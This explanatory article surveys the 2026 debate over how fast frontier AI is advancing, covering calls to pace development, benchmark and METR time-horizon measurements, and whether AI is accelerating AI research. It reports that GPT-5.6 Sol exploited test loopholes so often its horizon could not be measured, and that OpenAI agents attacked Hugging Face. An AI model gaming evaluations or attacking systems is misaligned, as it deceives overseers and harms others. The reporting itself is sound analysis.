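# The debate over how fast frontier AI is advancing and which safeguards it needs

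## The disagreement and the people in it

The frontier AI debate is about how fast the most capable artificial intelligence systems are improving, whether they have begun to speed up their own development, and which safeguards companies and governments should put around them. The participants include the companies that build the systems, their employees, outside researchers, American legislators and advisers to the Chinese government. Researchers had argued over these questions for years, but in 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began asking in public for limits on development, including at their own companies.

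### The terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because its ability is not general. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The frontier moves, so a model that is at the frontier in spring can be well behind it by winter. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

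Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and anyone can download and run them. This affects safety as well as competition, because once other people have a copy, the developer cannot recall the model or keep its restrictions in place. Tom's Hardware cited a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three to six months in September, and suggested that the lag for Chinese open-weight models might grow to nine months.

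Capability means what a model can do when someone uses it competently, whether or not its developer allows that use. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be capable of writing it. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, from a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a law that requires outside testing. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. Capability can grow without alignment improving, and this worries Amodei. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage.

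The most ambiguous term in the debate is recursive self-improvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and write, "We are not there yet." Three months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Both statements can be true because the term is also used for a partial form, in which AI systems write the code and run the experiments while people choose the research directions and judge the results.

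The two forms would also face different limits on their speed. Favaro and Clark appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Under partial self-improvement, those parts are the work humans still do. Anthropic's engineers, for example, already cannot review code as fast as its models produce it. Under full self-improvement, humans would no longer limit the pace, which would instead depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. On 30 November Amodei still put the full form in the future, though perhaps the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An announcement that self-improvement has begun could therefore refer to either form.

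### Three questions that people run together

Much of the public argument mixes up three questions.

1. How fast is capability rising?
2. How dangerous is a given level of capability?
3. What can anyone do about it, and at what cost?

The first question is a matter of measurement, even if people distrust the instruments. The second depends on how well aligned the models are, who has access to them and how good the defences are. The third is largely political, because it depends on whether rivals would accept the same limits and whether anyone could verify compliance. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, someone could think that progress is slow but today's models are already too dangerous, or that progress is extremely fast but mostly harmless.

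People who agree on how fast AI is advancing can still disagree about safeguards, as a meeting in Hong Kong in early December 2026 showed. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that panellists at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum spent much of their time on recursive self-improvement and agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. Amodei also believes this, and concludes that the law should set a speed limit. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, concluded the opposite, saying "Development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

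The agreement is looser than it sounds, since nobody is reported to have quantified the pace of AI progress. Some of the disagreement may also be about which safeguards AI needs. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the same forum that AI is an engineering system made by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature. Someone who accepts that claim about AI's danger has less reason to want to slow its development.

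### Five positions

Most people in the debate hold some version of one of five views. Four are answers to the third question, and the last rests on an answer to the second.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, that if humanity builds such a system with current methods and current understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". His claim leaves room for building superintelligence later, once somebody knows how to do it safely. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

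**Slow down together.** Amodei calls this pacing, which means limiting the rate of capability progress, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it wasn't, the company would stop. This camp is not sharply separate from the first. In June, Favaro and Clark had written that the world would do well to have the option of a temporary pause, and that Anthropic expected to join one if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This suggests that Anthropic objects partly to pausing alone.

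Altman wrote in September that pacing does not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). By 30 November he wanted limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as confidence in safety measures grows; NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) carries the full post. Agreement on the word "pacing" can hide differences over policy, though. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right" and named no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not count his reply, or Altman's, as an endorsement of the whole plan.

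Gao and Gong want AI to be **tested and regulated, but not slowed down**. Gong's model is civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with steady innovation, and he wants the law to require developers to report incidents. He also wants evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI rather than powerful figures with vested interests, which in context is a fairly pointed remark about Amodei and Altman. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the technical difference between this position and pacing. If a developer keeps building at full speed but holds each finished model back for longer to test it, the public sees new models later, while capability inside the company grows as fast as before. A limit on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would slow that growth.

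President Donald Trump is the most powerful person who wants AI development to keep going fast. He stresses winning the race against China and has signed executive orders to limit regulation by the states. TVW reported that he chose a voluntary arrangement over an industry-wide mandate, with developers letting US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. He responded to Amodei's proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026) relayed his remarks from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Johnson's point about China is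 an objection to a moratorium that would hold equally well if AI were very dangerous, so it cannot show that the danger is small.

Investors' money has mostly gone the same way. Outlook India noted that xAI raised $20 billion in one round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. An investment is weaker evidence of an opinion than a statement, since an investor can fear a race and still want a stake in the winner.

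Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that people overrate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He considers the biggest danger to be "capture and centralized control of AI", because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI. Other sceptics, whose argument TVW also summarised, say that talk of doomsday draws attention away from harms AI is doing now and could produce rules that favour the largest companies over their smaller competitors. People often hold both views, but the two lead to different policies. Someone who worries about present harms may want a great deal of regulation, but aimed at those harms instead of a takeover.

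### Three appeals before 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if this did not happen. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that outsiders could audit. The institute's announcement named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signatories. Elon Musk also signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*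 (2023). The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures.

Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. He argues that nobody could say what to do with the extra months, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. The letter seems less strange now than it did then. It quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models, and said that point had come.

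A second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May 2023. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and the heads of three frontier developers, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but the organisers pointed out in *Statement on AI Extinction* that none from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had done so. The preamble, more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), gave the purpose as opening up discussion.

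The warning asked for no particular measure, so a company could sign it without changing anything it did. On the first day, the Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether this was a marketing ploy, and such warnings have met the same suspicion ever since.

The third appeal, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, was much blunter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump aide Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin,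 2026), a version of the announcement, lists no head of a frontier developer among the notable signatories, though three had signed a 2023 appeal that used the word "extinction".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* recorded more than 50,000 signatures within weeks, and the count had reached 134,015 by August 2026, but no ban followed. It is unclear how much a ban would cover, because definitions of superintelligence differ. Hardin defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI vastly more capable than humans. A system could meet the first description well before it met the second. The Casar and Sanders bill has a related aim but goes further, because its ban would be permanent, while the statement's would lapse once both conditions were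 met.

### The year 2026

In January Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In June Anthropic asked for the option of a pause. In July employees of AI companies published a joint letter, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for pacing, and Trump refused. That month Washington and Beijing also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the White House issued a voluntary accord on superintelligence. In mid-October six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began examining new models inside Anthropic with access close to that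 of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In November American voters chose a Congress with a Democratic majority, and Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. On November 30 Amodei set out principles for a law, and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. Within days, in Hong Kong, Gao and Gong rejected the slowdown.

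## How fast frontier AI is advancing

People judge the pace of AI by test scores, the length of tasks a model can finish on its own, and economic effects, such as how many firms use AI and whether they earn more from it. These measures can move at very different speeds, and the two sides of the debate mostly cite different ones. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Hanania says that people like him, who regard AI as a normal technology, prefer market indicators. He quotes a critic who responds with capability trends.

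People debating AI progress were already talking past each other in late 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and many articles declared that AI had hit a wall. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* argued that progress was continuing in areas most people don't see, such as doctoral-level science questions and software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

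That example now looks less reliable. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 test problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the test's problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. Faulty checks lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so it is unclear exactly how well the 72% reflects coding ability.

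### Scores on tests

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a single benchmark is an unreliable guide. On this index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

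The rise has been fairly steady since then. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is too small to show a second acceleration.

The best evidence for a second acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined from August to October 2026. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

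There are other reasons for caution. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but says the unreleased models do not. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors, Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A company that starts from behind can also speed up without the frontier doing so. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

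Individual tests show more dramatic progress. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on it rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. Tier 4, its hardest part, opened in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

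The two scores come from different versions of the exam, though. Tier 4 had 50 problems at first and 43 after June 2026, when Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key can lower even a perfect solver's score, but it could not have reduced 98% to 5%, so most of the rise must be real.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because it tested the model with two different harnesses, the software that feeds a model information and manages its memory. The harness with the higher score used memory features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation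 treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which is still a large gain in half a year.

When models' scores on a test rise from nearly zero to nearly full marks, the models have crossed the test's range of difficulty. How quickly they crossed it depends partly on how narrow the range was. Karnofsky (2025) argued in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that it had become difficult to create a durable benchmark. He doubted that this was purely an artefact of measurement, because practical uses of AI were also growing quickly.

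### The mathematical proofs

In mathematics, AI systems have moved beyond exam questions to problems that people had not solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that results without such a proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The number of established theorems is therefore unknown and may be smaller than 722.

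A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called it "a claimed Lean proof". A little later, thezvi's *AI #196* said without the qualifier that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the hypothesis, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

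If Lean accepts a proof, a mistake in the reasoning is unlikely. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. It is less clear how much of this checking number theorists have done.

In an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued that the summer's mathematical results proved less novel than they looked once experts examined them. Their objection is to those results, and someone would have to show separately that it applies to the Riemann proof. Even if all the proofs hold up, they show what AI can do in the field where answers are easiest to check, and are poor evidence of how fast it is advancing elsewhere.

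### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is the most cited measure of the second kind of pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it to express AI capability in units of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four steps of the estimate.

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
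2. It pays skilled professionals to do them. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a spending limit, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

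The chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A model with this horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

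METR (2026) published the first five estimates below in January, when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), after METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
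| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The measured pace depends on the starting year. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024.

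These rates produce very different projections within a year. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. Starting from there, doubling every 89 days would increase the horizon about 17-fold in a year, to roughly 93 hours. Doubling every 196 days would increase it 3.6-fold, to about 19 hours, and the middle rate would bring it to 37 hours.

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, using a set of much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, METR's main finding was that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold in the nine months between Claude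 Opus 4.5 and Astra, doubling about every 100 days. This is only a rough check because the tasks had changed, but it clearly supports the faster rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the slow trend had pointed to a horizon of less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

### Where the measurement fails

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of that winter might be real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were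 unreliable with the tasks it then had.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although that figure often comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could change the doubling time.

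Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while the linear relationship roughly holds outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

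This affects the shortest doubling time, 89 days. In 2024 the leading models were crossing the easy stretch (METR put GPT-4o at five or six minutes), which probably explains some of that pace. But the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), a range entirely above the easy stretch. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but 113 days is much closer to 89 than to 196.

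In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued more broadly in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that a 50% pass mark is arbitrary. Fithian found that human time does track difficulty for AI over most of METR's tasks, which partly answers the first point but doesn't show that the same holds for other kinds of work. In September 2026, Marcus also disputed that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is either, though Astra had just done very well on its test.

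In response to criticism of its 50% pass mark, METR says that time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability grow at very similar rates. That supports the trend, but someone who wants to delegate work to a model cares about how long the horizon is. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 4 hours at 80% reliability, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. Many employers would find even 80% too low. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

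The worst measurement failure so far came in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. METR usually counts a run that exploits a loophole as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the horizon passed 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

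The scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20, which is over four doublings, or about a year of progress at 89 days per doubling. A model that looks for loopholes in a test may also do so in real work, where nobody reviews every run.

Finally, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR counts a task as two hours long if it would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, because someone who knows the project would be quicker. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where horizons also grew exponentially but from very different levels.

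The November update added tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but much less well where nobody can quickly check the answers.

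### Real work and the economy

Naam argues that progress on real work is far slower than the charts suggest. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. METR expected some gap, because experts on a project can be up to ten times faster than the people it timed, but it did not expect one this large.

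The choice of 80% makes the gap look bigger, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore somewhere near two to four hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks, so the gap at 50% is more like ten to twenty times. On real work, the success rate starts falling early but falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

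User feedback on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also suggests that a higher score can come with a less useful product. In late November the leading models were nearly tied on the Artificial Analysis index at their ordinary settings. But thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that feedback on Astra was mostly negative, and that the model solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted.

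AI adoption is rising even more slowly across the economy as a whole. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes, however, was flat at 37%.

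Software should show the effect first, because writing code is what the models do best. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Most of the extra code apparently never becomes a product, and people do not seem eager to use the extra products.

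Sceptics conclude from these numbers that the technology is weak. Bengio and colleagues instead argue that people need time to fit AI into their work, that real problems are messier than test questions, and that developers sometimes tune models to tests in ways that don't help with other tasks. The economic data can't yet show whether the cause is slow adoption or weak tools. McKinsey also published its survey before GPT-6 Astra came out, so its respondents were describing older models.

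### The word "exponential"

Growth is exponential, rather than merely fast, if the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. METR's horizon fits this definition well, and Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential described the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. An S-shaped curve also looks exponential early on, before it flattens, so no one can tell from a good fit when the growth will end. METR says only that it has seen no sign of slowing.

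The same progress can also be correctly described as steady or exponential, depending on the units. The Epoch index rises by a roughly constant number of points each year. According to Naam, about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double every 111 to 130 days, which is close to what METR measures directly.

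In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive ability as computing power grows. Researchers have measured a narrower relationship, in which a model's errors in predicting text fall by a regular proportion each time its developers multiply the computing power by the same factor. Each further improvement of the same size therefore costs several times as much as the last. The steady gains of recent years have needed exponential growth in spending, and scaling laws alone don't show that better text prediction will lead to what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

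AI is advancing faster than it did before 2024 on tests and on software tasks with checkable answers. The length of the software tasks it can complete now doubles in about four months instead of seven. The claim that progress sped up again in 2026 rests mainly on one company's internal index and on evidence that the company redacted. AI is also improving at work that needs judgment, though from a much lower level, and there isn't enough data over time to measure how fast. There is no visible acceleration in firms' profits.

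## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Most calls for restraint in 2026 rest on the view that progress has sped up because AI has begun to accelerate AI research. Amodei gave this as the first of his two reasons for pacing. He wrote that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. An acceleration caused by AI could reinforce itself, whereas one caused by bigger budgets should last about as long as the budgets keep growing.

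### The feedback argument

The argument has four steps.

1. AI systems do a growing share of the work of AI research.
2. Research therefore goes faster.
3. Faster research produces better AI sooner.
4. The better AI speeds up research again.

The mathematician I. J. Good made a version of the argument that AI could speed up AI research in 1965, when he imagined a machine clever enough to design better machines. Recent versions depend more on how many copies of an AI can be run than on how clever it is. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A company whose AI matched those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

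Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 others made the same argument in a paper in September 2026. The 20 included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who both signed in a personal capacity. The group thinks years of progress could shrink into months or less, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They call this outcome uncertain, because hardware limits, the difficulty of automating all of the work, or diminishing returns from research could slow or prevent it. Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders can't, so their support is some evidence for the argument. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the company figures that InfoCom quotes from the paper.

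Diminishing returns are the main theoretical objection. Better AI speeds up research, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and the loop only strengthens if the first effect is larger. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 30% faster, while the next improvement of the same size takes 20% more work. Each generation then takes 1.2/1.3, or about 92%, as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If the two percentages are swapped, each generation takes about 108% as long as the last, and progress slows down even though each generation makes research faster.

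Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Good skipped this condition. They separate three things that people often treat as one.

- **Automatability** means that AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration** means that AI keeps speeding up progress with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.
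- **An intelligence explosion**, in the strict sense, means that capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

The last of these follows from the first example above. If every generation takes 12/13 as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 13 times the length of the first. No real process would continue like that, because the percentages would change. Cunningham and colleagues expect such changes, and note that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be remarkable.

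The test scores and time horizons in the previous section can't show by themselves whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are hiring and buying chips, and the number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

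### Bottlenecks

AI doesn't speed up every part of research equally. If a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 hours of the work ten times faster but leaves the other 20 unchanged, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than 5 times faster.

After that change, the 20 untouched hours make up 71% of the project. Making AI better at the tasks it already does could not bring the total below those 20 hours. If AI learned to do half of the untouched work at the same tenfold speed, though, the project would take 19 hours, 5.3 times as fast as without AI. The last tasks to be automated add the most speed, which is why sceptics ask what AI still can't do and believers watch for signs that it can do those tasks.

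This arithmetic also means that research can speed up a great deal before AI can do all of it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

Human labour is one of the bottlenecks, as with code review at Anthropic. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Computing power also limits how much AI can speed up research. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An AI that came up with ideas ten times as fast would still have to wait for the same chips to test them. It might need fewer experiments if it chose them better, but attempts to estimate how far extra thinking can replace extra chips have been inconclusive.

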